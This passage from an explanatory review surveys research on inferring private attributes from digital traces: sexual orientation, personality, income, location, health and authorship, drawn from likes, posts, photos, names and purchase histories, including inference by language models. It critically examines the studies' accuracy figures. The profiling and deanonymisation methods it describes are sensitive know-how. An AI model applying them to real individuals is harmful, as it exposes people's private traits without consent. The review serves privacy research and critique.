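| African American or Caucasian | Profile photo, judged by eye | AUC 0.95 |
| Gender | Facebook profile | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | "Interested in" field | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual, women | "Interested in" field | AUC 0.75 |
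| Relationship status; use of alcohol, cigarettes and drugs | Profile; survey | AUC 0.65–0.73 |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | Survey | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | Facebook profile | r = 0.75 |
| Density and size of friendship network | Facebook profile | r = 0.52 and 0.47 |
| Openness | Questionnaire | r = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | Questionnaire | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | Reasoning test | r = 0.39 |
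| Other Big Five traits and life satisfaction | Questionnaires | r = 0.17–0.30 |

Kosinski and colleagues describe the third result as telling gay from heterosexual men correctly "in 88% of cases", which is easy to misread. Each case is a pair of one gay and one heterosexual man, and 88% is the share of pairs in which the model gives the gay man the higher score. Only 4.3% of the men in the study had a profile that marked them as gay. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.88 could correctly classify about 80% of the gay men and 80% of the heterosexual men. At the study's 4.3% rate, about 15% of the men it flagged as gay would actually be gay.

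Avoiding obvious giveaways does not reliably hide an attribute. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied instead on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were each weak evidence. Some links had no obvious explanation, such as the one between liking curly fries and high intelligence, which was among the best predictors of that trait. Even one random like allowed a guess somewhat better than chance, and each additional like improved the guess by less.

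Everyone in the sexual orientation test had filled in the relevant Facebook field, so the model's accuracy for men who conceal their orientation is unknown.

Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, also used likes, together with status updates, to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. Their predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43. The Facebook data explained a further 6–16% of the variation in income after the researchers had accounted for a range of socio-demographic facts, such as age and education.

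### Computers against friends

Human accuracy is a useful benchmark for the 0.4 correlation for personality. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from the volunteers' likes correlated with their own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, only spouses came close to the computer's accuracy.

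The comparison favours the computer in one respect, because the model was trained on other volunteers' likes and answers to the same questionnaire to predict how people describe themselves. A friend who rates somebody as less generous than they claim to be is scored as less accurate, even though the friend may be right.

Youyou and colleagues partly answered this by checking the judgments against other facts about the person. The computer's scores predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the person's own ratings. But likes can also reveal this information directly. Liking a senator's page shows something about a person's politics, whatever their personality, and some of that information may end up in the computer's "openness" score.

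### What a personality score measures

The Big Five are five personality scales, and most people fall somewhere near the middle of each. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* lists the narrower qualities that make up each trait. Openness includes a taste for fantasy and art, conscientiousness includes order and self-discipline, and extraversion includes warmth and excitement-seeking. Agreeableness includes trust and modesty, and neuroticism includes anxiety, hostility and self-consciousness. People fill in questionnaires by rating how well various statements describe them, and their score for each trait is the average of the relevant answers.

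Suppose a system's extraversion scores correlate at 0.4 with such a questionnaire, and both follow bell curves. Given two random people, the system will pick the more extraverted one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the system places someone one standard deviation above average, higher than 84% of people, the best estimate of their questionnaire score is only the 66th percentile. The 95% range runs from the 8th percentile to the 99th, and there is a one in three chance that they are less extraverted than average.

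Part of this uncertainty comes from the questionnaire, since people's answers vary over time and a short questionnaire covers each trait with only a few statements. Psychologists call the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise of this kind the reliability. Noise on either side weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \, \rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ is the reliability of the system's scores and $\rho_y$ that of the questionnaire. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5, a system that knew everyone's true openness exactly would still score only √0.5, or about 0.71.

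In the likes study, people's openness scores correlated at only 0.50 when they took the questionnaire twice. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that likes, at 0.43, were roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. This is a fair reading, but it reflects the weakness of a 20-item test covering five traits as much as the strength of likes. Dividing 0.43 by 0.71, the square root of 0.50, gives an estimated true correlation of 0.61, which leaves most of the variation in openness unexplained. For the other traits, likes did only about half as well as a second test. The longer questionnaire that Youyou and colleagues used probably accounts for some of their higher figure.

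Correcting for reliability estimates how strongly the traces and the trait are related. It doesn't make any guess about a person more accurate.

### Dark traits in the posts of 266 people

The "Dark Triad" consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) covers a study in which Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues compared seven programs that predict these traits from Facebook posts. They used the 15 latest status updates from each of 266 people, who were recruited through a website for small paid tasks and answered a questionnaire on each trait. Software counted words of various types in each person's updates, and the researchers added age and gender, for a total of 144 variables.

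Random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, had the lowest error for all three traits. It clearly outperformed the other methods in 15 of 18 comparisons. Plain linear regression did much worse, as expected with fewer than two people per variable. Swearing and words about perception and action were among the main signals of psychopathy. Age and gender mattered about as much as word choice for narcissism, and more than word choice for Machiavellianism.

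This is much weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The study measured which program made the smallest errors, and its error figures are meaningful only relative to each other, so they don't show how well even the best program would identify a narcissist. A program could also have the smallest errors on Machiavellianism without learning much from the posts, largely by predicting higher scores for young men than for older women, for example, since young men tend to score higher.

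*The Dark Side of Facebook* (2014) had earlier found that the meaning of people's status updates predicted psychopathy and narcissism. It used 304 people, and Leberecht and colleagues also started with 304, from a dataset that other researchers had collected. The two studies may well share the same volunteers, in which case the second does not independently confirm the first. In another study, described in PsyPost's *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*, estimates of dark traits computed from participants' text had no significant association with their questionnaire answers.

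### Language models without labelled examples

Language models can attempt to predict personality traits without first training on data from people who have taken personality tests. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 status updates from each of 1,000 myPersonality users and had the models rate each user's Big Five traits without examples of correct ratings.

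The average correlation with the users' own answers was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. A model trained specifically on Facebook language had earlier averaged 0.37. The language models came close to their best results with far fewer than 200 updates. For 68 users, Peters and Matz also had ratings by Facebook friends, based on only ten questions. These correlated with the users' answers at 0.30 on average, about the same as the language models' ratings. With so few people, however, the margin of error for any one trait is more than 0.2 either way.

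The models' ratings also distorted the differences between women and men. In the questionnaires, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. Both models rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but their ratings showed no difference in neuroticism. The models ranked people about as accurately among women as among men, so the distortion affected the level of the scores more than their order.

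Newer models have not clearly done better on posts. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. They ran each model ten times and averaged all the estimates, but the correlations with questionnaire scores were only 0.13 to 0.23. The questionnaire had just two items per trait, and correcting for its low reliability raised the range to 0.18 to 0.31. For openness, the reliability was 0.42, so the observed correlation of 0.20 became 0.20/√0.42 = 0.31.

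The two models agreed with each other (0.58 to 0.83) far more than with the users. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. It could come from real signals in the posts or, equally, from shared stereotypes about what an agreeable person sounds like.

Results from speech are stronger, though less consistent. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score transcripts of video diaries and of people saying whatever came to mind. The average of the models' scores matched self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings from friends and relatives usually do. According to the University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study had more than 160 participants. The release reports that the models often beat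 ratings from friends or family, but later adds that the study didn't test this. The comparison is with figures from earlier research on other people.

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) had almost no success with a similar approach in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5 mini transcripts of interviews with 518 people, averaging about 3,000 words each, and the correlations between its personality estimates and the questionnaire scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.16. Larger models might have done better, and people answering set questions may reveal less about themselves than people who can talk about anything.

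After further training on 80% of the labelled interviews, GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the rest, but stayed below zero for openness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that models without such training did worst.

The correlation of 0.72 is suspiciously high. The questionnaire's reliability for conscientiousness was 0.69, so the formula implies a true correlation of about 0.86. The 518 people came from five separate studies, of firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, survivors of injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and the interview questions differed between studies. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model could score well by recognising which group someone belongs to. More training data would then add little once the model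 had learned to tell the groups apart. In a test with a simpler model, the correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.58 with 82 training interviews to 0.48 with 414, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that untuned settings may partly explain this. Testing the models within each group would show how well they predict conscientiousness when they can't rely on differences between groups.

### Ranking groups and reading individuals

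Critics object that this research presents weak differences between groups as knowledge of individuals. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (2026), a study of how people respond aloud to pictures, argues that a correlation shows only that a system puts people in roughly the right order, not that anyone's score is right. In the Italian study, for example, the combined estimates of conscientiousness correlated positively with the questionnaire but were wrong by an average of 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for random guesses. The models underestimated nearly everyone's conscientiousness.

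The openness estimates in that study have a correlation of 0.20 with the questionnaire, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. Marengo and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 72% of the variance, but that is "relative to random guesses".

Defenders can reply that the models do respond to the individual, if only weakly. Marengo and colleagues controlled for age and sex, so their correlations can't just reflect the models' guesses about those two attributes. Better evidence comes from *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), in which 108 people recorded a diary for about a minute a day over roughly two weeks. Six language models scored the diaries for signs of psychological problems such as anxiety and impulsiveness. The average correlation with the participants'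 own daily reports was 0.42 between people and 0.28 for changes within the same person. A stereotype about young women or firefighters can't explain why a model rates somebody as more troubled on Tuesday than on Monday. The models' scores for every type of problem were also related to trained interviewers' findings. However, these participants were describing how they felt, which people do less often in ordinary posts.

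The reply shows that there is a signal, but the critics are right that it is too weak to judge one person. If an advertiser looks for the most extraverted tenth of the population using a system with a correlation of 0.4, about 27% of the people it picks will belong to that tenth, against 10% if it picked at random. Most of the advertisements still go to people outside that tenth, but the advertiser may profit if extraverts respond to them. Leberecht and colleagues mention another possible use, screening job applicants who consent. If an employer used equally accurate scores to reject the tenth of applicants rated least conscientious, more than a fifth of those rejected would be more conscientious than average.

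## Language models that read a person's posts

Language models are no better than older trained models at scoring personality from posts, but they do much better on facts such as where someone lives or what they do for a living. Posts often mention places, prices, schools and jobs, and a language model has already learned a lot about these from its training text, so it needs no labelled examples. Kosinski and colleagues used data from 58,466 volunteers to predict attributes from likes, whereas anyone can give a language model one stranger's posts and ask about any attribute.

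Staab and colleagues tested whether a language model is less accurate when it hasn't been trained for the task. GPT-4 correctly guessed the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 Twitter users from the 2018 PAN contest. The best contest entry, trained on 3,000 labelled accounts, scored 82.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers couldn't access the contest's hidden test set and used some of its training accounts instead. In another experiment, they gave GPT-4 a few facts, such as area, job and marital status, from the US census records of 1,000 New York residents born abroad, and had it guess a missing one. For place of birth, income and sex, it was nearly as accurate as a conventional classifier trained on about 100,000 such records.

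### From a cue to a guess

In one example that Staab and colleagues wrote to resemble real Reddit comments, the writer complains about a nasty intersection on their commute: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." GPT-4 guessed that the writer lived in Melbourne. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, which Melbourne uses at some junctions to keep cars off the tram tracks. The phrase is rare in most English text and often appears near mentions of Melbourne, so a model trained on enough text will link the two. The words "commute" and "always" also suggest that the writer lives there rather than having visited once.

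Bayes' rule shows how far such a cue should shift a guess. If $a$ is the attribute (living in Melbourne) and $c$ is the cue,

$$\frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(\text{not } a \mid c)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(\text{not } a)} \times \frac{P(c \mid a)}{P(c \mid \text{not } a)}$$

The left side is the odds of the attribute after reading the cue. The first fraction on the right is the odds before reading it, which come from the base rate. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as common the cue is among people with the attribute as among people without it. Suppose 1% of a forum's users live in Melbourne, and they are 500 times as likely as other users to complain about hook turns on their commute. Such a complaint raises the odds that a user lives in Melbourne from 1:99 to 500:99, which is a probability of 83%.

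Few cues are this strong, but weak ones add up. With several independent cues, the reader multiplies all their likelihood ratios. Take an invented user of a forum where 30% of people have low incomes, and three of that user's posts:

| Cue | Likelihood ratio for low income | Probability of low income |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for dinners that cost under $2 | 2 | 46% |
| Takes extra shifts at weekends | 1.5 | 39% |
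| Has an essay due on Monday | 3 | 56% |
| All three, if independent | 9 | 79% |

Together, these posts make a low income fairly likely, even though none of them reveals much by itself and the user may have written them months apart.

The calculation assumes that the cues are independent, but they probably aren't. The essay suggests that the user is a student. If students of all incomes cook cheaply and work at weekends, the other two posts add nothing once the reader knows the user is a student, and the probability stays at 56%. Someone who multiplies anyway will be too confident, and the error grows with the number of posts. Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the same problem arises when they read a long history of related cues.

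### The PersonalReddit experiment

Staab and colleagues ran their main experiment on their PersonalReddit dataset, which contains 5,814 comments from 520 randomly chosen profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016. The comments come from 381 forums that the researchers thought likely to reveal personal attributes. Many of these forums are about a particular city, state or country.

Two of the researchers read the profiles and labelled eight attributes wherever they could. They also rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. Their published examples, again invented, illustrate the hardness ratings. Inferring the age of a writer who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six is level 2. If the writer says "first grade" instead, the inference is level 3, because the reader must also know how old first-graders are. At levels 4 and 5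 the labellers could use a search engine. In one level 5 example, the writer recalls being pushed as a baby around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum, and the answer is Athens.

The researchers dropped labels with a certainty below 3, which left 1,066. Nine language models then read the comments and gave three ranked guesses for each attribute. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its three guesses for 95.2%.

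| Attribute | Possible answers | Labels | GPT-4, first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | Any place | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 4 | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | Any place | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | Within five years | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | Any job | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 6 levels | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 5 bands | 40 | 62.5% |

The score for location is the most impressive of these, since the model had to name a place without a list of options. The overall figure is high partly because sex and relationship status, which have few possible answers, make up 42% of the labels. If all eight attributes counted equally, GPT-4's accuracy would be 81%. The top-3 figure is inflated even more, because three guesses always cover both sexes and three of the four relationship statuses. GPT-4's wrong answers on income were often close, such as "low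 income" for somebody with none, and allowing a second guess raised its accuracy on income to 87%.

Larger models did better. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. Accuracy mostly fell as hardness rose, but GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3, with 84.2% against 77.9% on the five attributes for which Staab and colleagues give exact figures by level. Level 4 often requires an obscure fact, such as where people drink a certain local drink, which a model trained on much of the web may have learned. At level 5, GPT-4 got 9 of only 13 labels right, or 69.2%.

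The labelling could have raised or lowered the models' scores. The labellers could see which forum each comment came from, but the models could not. For 51 labels, the forum's name was the labellers' only clue, as when somebody posts in a forum about Houston. This put the models at a disadvantage, although GPT-4 still inferred many of these attributes from the text. On the other hand, the researchers probably raised the scores by choosing revealing forums and keeping only the labels they were fairly sure of. They kept about a quarter of the 4,160 labels possible for the 520 people. A second labeller checked part of the data, and GPT-4 scored 92.7% on the labels that both labellers agreed on. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be the labellers' mistakes, though labels that two people agree on are probably also easier to infer.

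GPT-4 needed 27.5 minutes and about $20 for the work that had taken the labellers 112 hours, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. Staab and colleagues therefore estimate that the model costs a hundredth as much as a person. They also estimate that it is 240 times as fast, but this compares one person with GPT-4 handling eight requests at once. Handling one request at a time, it would have been about 30 times as fast. Running many requests at once is easy for software, however. The price of using GPT-4 also fell to a third soon after the study first appeared, so the saving is now, if anything, larger than they estimated.

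### Which posts a guess depends on

Language models can explain their guesses, often convincingly, though the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of a scientific peer review. The model listed three cues: the reviewer called themselves a wellbeing researcher, made a specialist point about income and happiness, and combined British spelling with slightly non-native phrasing. It said the specialist point left only a few candidates and the language ruled out most of them. The low-income example involves the same kind of reasoning.

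GraphProfiler, the system built by Khan and colleagues, allows a stricter check of each guess. It uses GPT-4o to turn each post into entries in a network of people, places, activities and the links between them, and records which post each entry came from. It cites the entries behind each guess about an attribute, and software traces these back to the posts. Its accuracy, 86.7% on SynthPAI and 84.6% on PANDORA (for age and sex only), is slightly lower than GPT-4o's accuracy when given the posts directly.

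On PANDORA, GraphProfiler typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. To test whether the cited posts mattered, Khan and colleagues took 30 users from each dataset whose attributes GraphProfiler had guessed correctly. They deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the network and asked for the attributes again. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of posts at random.

| Posts deleted | Still correct, PANDORA | Still correct, SynthPAI |
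|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| Cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |

Deleting a few random posts from a long history turned 12% of the correct guesses on PANDORA into wrong ones. The test began only with correct guesses, and some of those would have been lucky and would have changed on a second attempt anyway. The effect of the cited posts is therefore the difference between the last two rows, about 15 percentage points in each dataset. On PANDORA, with two attributes for each of 30 users, that is around nine guesses. Most guesses stayed correct without the cited posts, because long histories tend to reveal the same attribute in several places.

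When GPT-4o read only the cited posts, it got 51.9% of the attributes right on PANDORA, compared with 7.5% when it read the same number of random posts. Random guessing would score higher than 7.5% on sex, so the model presumably gave no answer in most of the random cases. Khan and colleagues describe a SynthPAI user whose posts mention budgeting, part-time work and studying. GraphProfiler rated this user's income "low". It gave the same answer after random posts were deleted, but switched to "medium" after the posts it had cited were deleted.

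### Places from photographs

Photographs also contain clues to a person's location, even without a famous landmark or a stored GPS position. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six regions of the world and removed any with landmarks or other direct signs of the location. Their method has a model list the visible clues, then narrow the location from a broad region to a specific point. Gemini 3 Flash came within 1 km of the true location for 25.7% of the photos and within 25 km for 58.5%. The figures for GPT-5 mini were 17.0% and 48.4%. The method cost 12 to 17 cents per photo.

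Climate, vegetation and building style usually reveal only the region where a photo was taken, while finding the exact spot tends to depend on small, distinctive local details. When Shi and colleagues edited such details to suggest a different place, the share of photos that Gemini located within 1 km fell to 3.8%. The edits both removed true clues and added false ones, so the drop doesn't show how much the true clues contributed on their own.

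These models may also have recognised some of the pictures from their training data, since all but 46 of the 525 photos came from existing research collections that include the coordinates. The researchers' own group took the other 46, which would make a cleaner but small test.

In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, an error of 1 km leaves a circle containing nearly 16,000 people. But if the photo shows the person's own street, other attributes can quickly narrow this down. On the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for a postal area, about 76% of the people in the circle would have a combination of birth date and gender that nobody else there shares.

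### Newer models, and writers they recognise

It is hard to measure how much language models have improved at attribute inference since GPT-4, because PersonalReddit is private and other researchers can't run newer models on it. *SPARC* (2026), which studies transcribed speech, calls creating datasets a central challenge for this reason. It mentions one large alternative, RedDust, which has labels for more than 300,000 Reddit users. The labels come from what users said about themselves, so they cover people who are open about their personal attributes.

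The available results for newer models are uneven. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored GPT-5.2's statements about users based on their chats. More than 85% of the answers about interests and languages got one of the two highest marks, compared with only 45% of those about family composition. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about a dozen cases per attribute, so these figures are imprecise. Still, it is plausible that a chat reveals someone's interests more readily than the number of their children.

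Stereotypes also remain a problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six models on writing deliberately chosen to be untypical of its author's age. The models misjudged the age, their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and explaining their answers did not lead them to correct the mistake. An average accuracy of 85% can hide this problem because the errors fall mainly on people who are unusual for their group.

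Newer models have become better at recognising who wrote a post. Desai and colleagues gave models a single Reddit comment and asked for the username, without web access or a list of candidates. The comments were written after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right user for 31% of the comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier.

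Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen before. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Desai and colleagues had the model rate its familiarity with each username, then repeated the test five times. Fable 5.2 was right every time for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments by users it rated completely unfamiliar. Its confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether it was right. In the tests on public writing, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were correct.

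Attribute inference is harder to test when a model can recognise the writer, because it may have learned their home town from an older post and would then appear to have inferred it from the new one. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found almost no memorised comments in their data, so this was a minor concern for ordinary forum users. However, they looked only for comments that a model could repeat word for word, and a model can be familiar with a writer without being able to do that. When Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, it could often imitate the user. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it was familiar with and had also identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the right user. Tests of current models on active public accounts therefore probably measure a mixture of inference and recall. For someone who posts rarely or has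 just opened an account, the model still has to rely mostly on the text.

### What a model associates with a bare name

Unlike a person's posts, a name gives a language model almost no text to interpret. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) introduces LMP2, a tool that lets people check what a language model associates with their full name. Staufer and Morehouse tested it with 303 European Union residents, who could choose among 50 attributes and judged for themselves whether GPT-4o's answers were correct. The model's top guess was right 45% of the time.

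GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 attributes. It did best on sex or gender, at 94.4%, followed by sexual orientation at 82.9% and native language at 77.8%. It was right about 74% of the time on eye and hair colour. It did worst on height, date of birth and weight.

Most of the successes have simpler explanations than the model having memorized information about the person. First names usually reveal gender, and surnames often suggest a native language. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported an accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 28.4% for the others. A system that always answered "heterosexual" would probably do about as well on sexual orientation.

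The results for eye colour are more puzzling, since a name is little guide to it beyond suggesting a person's likely origins. Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o was often right even about less common traits such as blue eyes, so it wasn't just giving the most common answer. But their method, LMP2, gives part of the answer away. It takes the first two letters of the participant's true answer, mixes them with 20 random two-letter fragments, and has the model complete a sentence about the person from each fragment. For a participant with blue eyes, one of the fragments is "bl". The random fragments always contain a vowel, so they can never be "bl", "br" or "gr", which begin the words for most eye colours. This means the only fragment that clearly points to a common colour is the one from the participant's own answer.

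LMP2 compares the model's answers with those it gives about an unnamed "this person", which should remove some of this effect, though it is unclear how much remains. Until someone repeats the study without the hint, the 45% is best read as an upper estimate of what GPT-4o can produce from an ordinary person's name.

There is some sign that the models recall facts about people rather than guess them. Participants reported an accuracy of 60.8% for facts that they had seen or put online, and 32.2% for other facts, but facts that people put online may also be easier to guess. The evidence of recall is much stronger for famous people. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) report in a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, that the larger models often gave public figures' religion, party membership and sexual orientation with a precision above 0.8. The models were much less confident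 about invented names, but still gave odd default answers, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from a model's answer alone whether it memorised a fact, inferred it from the name or guessed it from the base rate. Attributes with many possible values are a partial exception. The chance of guessing a full date of birth is less than 1 in 35,000, so a model that gives the right one has almost certainly seen it. GPT-4o gave the correct date for many famous people, but date of birth was among its least accurate attributes for the 303 ordinary participants, which suggests it had memorised few such details about them.

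## Traits and intentions from purchases, transactions and phone data

A company that wants to know more about a customer usually has a record of what they have done, so it seldom has to rely on their name. Shops, banks, apps and advertising platforms record purchases, payments, visits and clicks automatically. Each record is a row in a table, with fields such as the date, amount and shop, so software can count and compare rows without interpreting language.

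These records are also harder to fake than posts. Anyone can claim online to eat at expensive restaurants, but creating a record of card payments there requires spending the money. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, borrow a distinction from psychology between "identity claims", which people make deliberately to show others who they are, and "behavioral residues", which they leave unintentionally. Facebook likes are mostly identity claims, while supermarket payments are mostly residues. But a residue can easily reflect the wrong person, since people buy gifts, share accounts and pay for their children.

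Private companies hold most of this data and trade it. The New York Times' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) listed what the American retailer Target could buy about its customers, including their job history, ethnicity, political leanings, and any bankruptcy or divorce. Target would not say what it bought. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Gravy Analytics, a data broker that US regulators sanctioned in 2024 for selling people's locations without their consent. Its data came from about a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. In 2025 hackers stole terabytes of location data from the company.

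### From raw payments to a prediction

A raw bank record may contain little more than a date, an amount and an abbreviated company name. Software first identifies the company and assigns it to a category, such as groceries or flights. It then turns each customer's history into a fixed set of numbers, called features. A feature can be a yes or no for a category, as in the table of likes, or the share of the customer's spending in that category. Using shares makes rich and poor customers easier to compare. Features can also describe timing. *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, a study of 1,306 bank customers, measured how variable, persistent and bursty their spending was. A model trained on customers whose attributes are known then predicts the attribute from the features.

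Features like these lose most of the order in which things happened. A sequence model keeps it by learning to predict each action from the ones before. If $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are a customer's actions so far, the model estimates

$$P(x_{t+1} = a \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

for every possible next action $a$. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way. Training adjusts the model to make the following sum, taken over all customers $u$ and all their actions, as small as possible:

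$$-\sum_u \sum_t \log P(x_{u,t+1} \mid x_{u,1}, \dots, x_{u,t})$$

The sum is small when the model gave a high probability to what customers did next. To predict well, the model has to condense each customer's history into a list of numbers, which researchers can then use as features for predicting a trait. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) cites a model of this kind trained on five billion card transactions across 180 banks.

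### Personality from bank accounts

Gladstone and colleagues recruited 2,193 users of a British money management app, which pools transactions from all of a person's accounts, and obtained two million spending records covering a year. The participants answered ten questions about the Big Five personality traits, three about materialism and one about self-control. The researchers built features by hand, sorting the payments into 279 categories and grouping the merchants into 34 themes such as fast food and coffee shops. They then trained a random forest on these features.

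Its predictions correlated with the Big Five scores at only 0.15 on average, with openness lowest at 0.12. The correlations for the two narrower traits, materialism and self-control, averaged 0.30, with materialism at 0.33. Materialistic people spent relatively more on jewellery and less on donations, while people with good self-control paid less in bank charges. If the scores follow bell curves, predictions with a correlation of 0.33 would identify the more materialistic of two random people 61% of the time. For a trait predicted at 0.15, the figure would be 55%.

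Correcting for the short questionnaire raised the Big Five average to 0.21, still well below the results from Facebook likes. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that residues may be weaker evidence of personality than identity claims, and that bills and spending on other people add noise. Likes may also predict questionnaire scores better because questionnaires record how people see themselves, which is close to what people express through likes.

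Age and gender alone gave an average correlation of 0.11 across all seven traits, compared with 0.19 for spending. This comparison favors the spending data, because the researchers had to guess gender from first names and could not do so for 46% of participants. Adding age and gender to the spending data raised the average only to 0.20. Using only one month of spending data gave an average of 0.15.

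### Shopping histories

Purchases are better evidence of demographic facts than of personality. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data from 4,248 American Amazon customers who donated their purchase histories and answered a survey. The researchers trained a separate model for each attribute, using only whether each customer had ever bought something in each of 1,619 categories. The AUC was 0.91 for predicting whether a customer was female, 0.87 for whether they were 55 or older, and 0.81 for whether they were Black.

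The AUC for diabetes was only 0.61, but the survey asked whether anyone in the household or anyone sharing the account had the condition. Among customers who lived alone and did not share their account, the AUC rose to 0.82. That figure is probably based on few cases, since only 516 customers in the whole sample reported diabetes and the researchers tested each model on a fifth of the users.

A few products are strong evidence of a particular trait. Buying a sharps container, used to dispose of needles, multiplied the odds that a customer had diabetes by more than seven. If a customer's other purchases put their chance of diabetes at 12%, the sample average, buying the container raises the estimate to about 49%. Buying rolling paper multiplied the odds that a customer used marijuana by more than 30. Predicting gender depended much less on any single product, and the models still reached an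 AUC above 0.8 with a random 15% of the categories.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues gave histories from the same dataset to a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had no labelled customers to learn from. It did about as well as the trained models on diabetes but much worse on smoking.

| Attribute | Trained model, AUC | Language model, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Marijuana | 0.63 | 0.60 |
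| Alcohol | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Cigarettes | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The comparison is rough because Mitsuhashi and colleagues counted people who had recently stopped smoking as smokers, whereas Berke and colleagues left them out, and the two tests used different selections of customers. A larger language model might also do better. Still, the gap for cigarettes makes sense because Amazon does not sell them, so a model has to rely on indirect signs. A trained model can learn these signs from customers who are known to smoke, while a language model must have learned them beforehand.

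### A language model at a bank

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also describe a system that a major Japanese bank uses for marketing, covering tens of millions of customers. Running a language model on every customer's history would be expensive, so the system instead runs it on about 50,000 common combinations of a company and a payment direction (whether the customer pays the company or receives money from it). For each combination, the model lists likely attributes and estimates how common they are. The system then assigns those attributes to every customer with a matching transaction.

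What a transaction reveals depends heavily on whether the person paid or was paid. For a firm that offers housekeeping, babysitting and elderly care, the model guessed that a paying customer was a busy parent in a two-income household (score 0.45) or someone reducing the burden of caring for a relative (0.25). A person who received money from the firm was probably on its staff.

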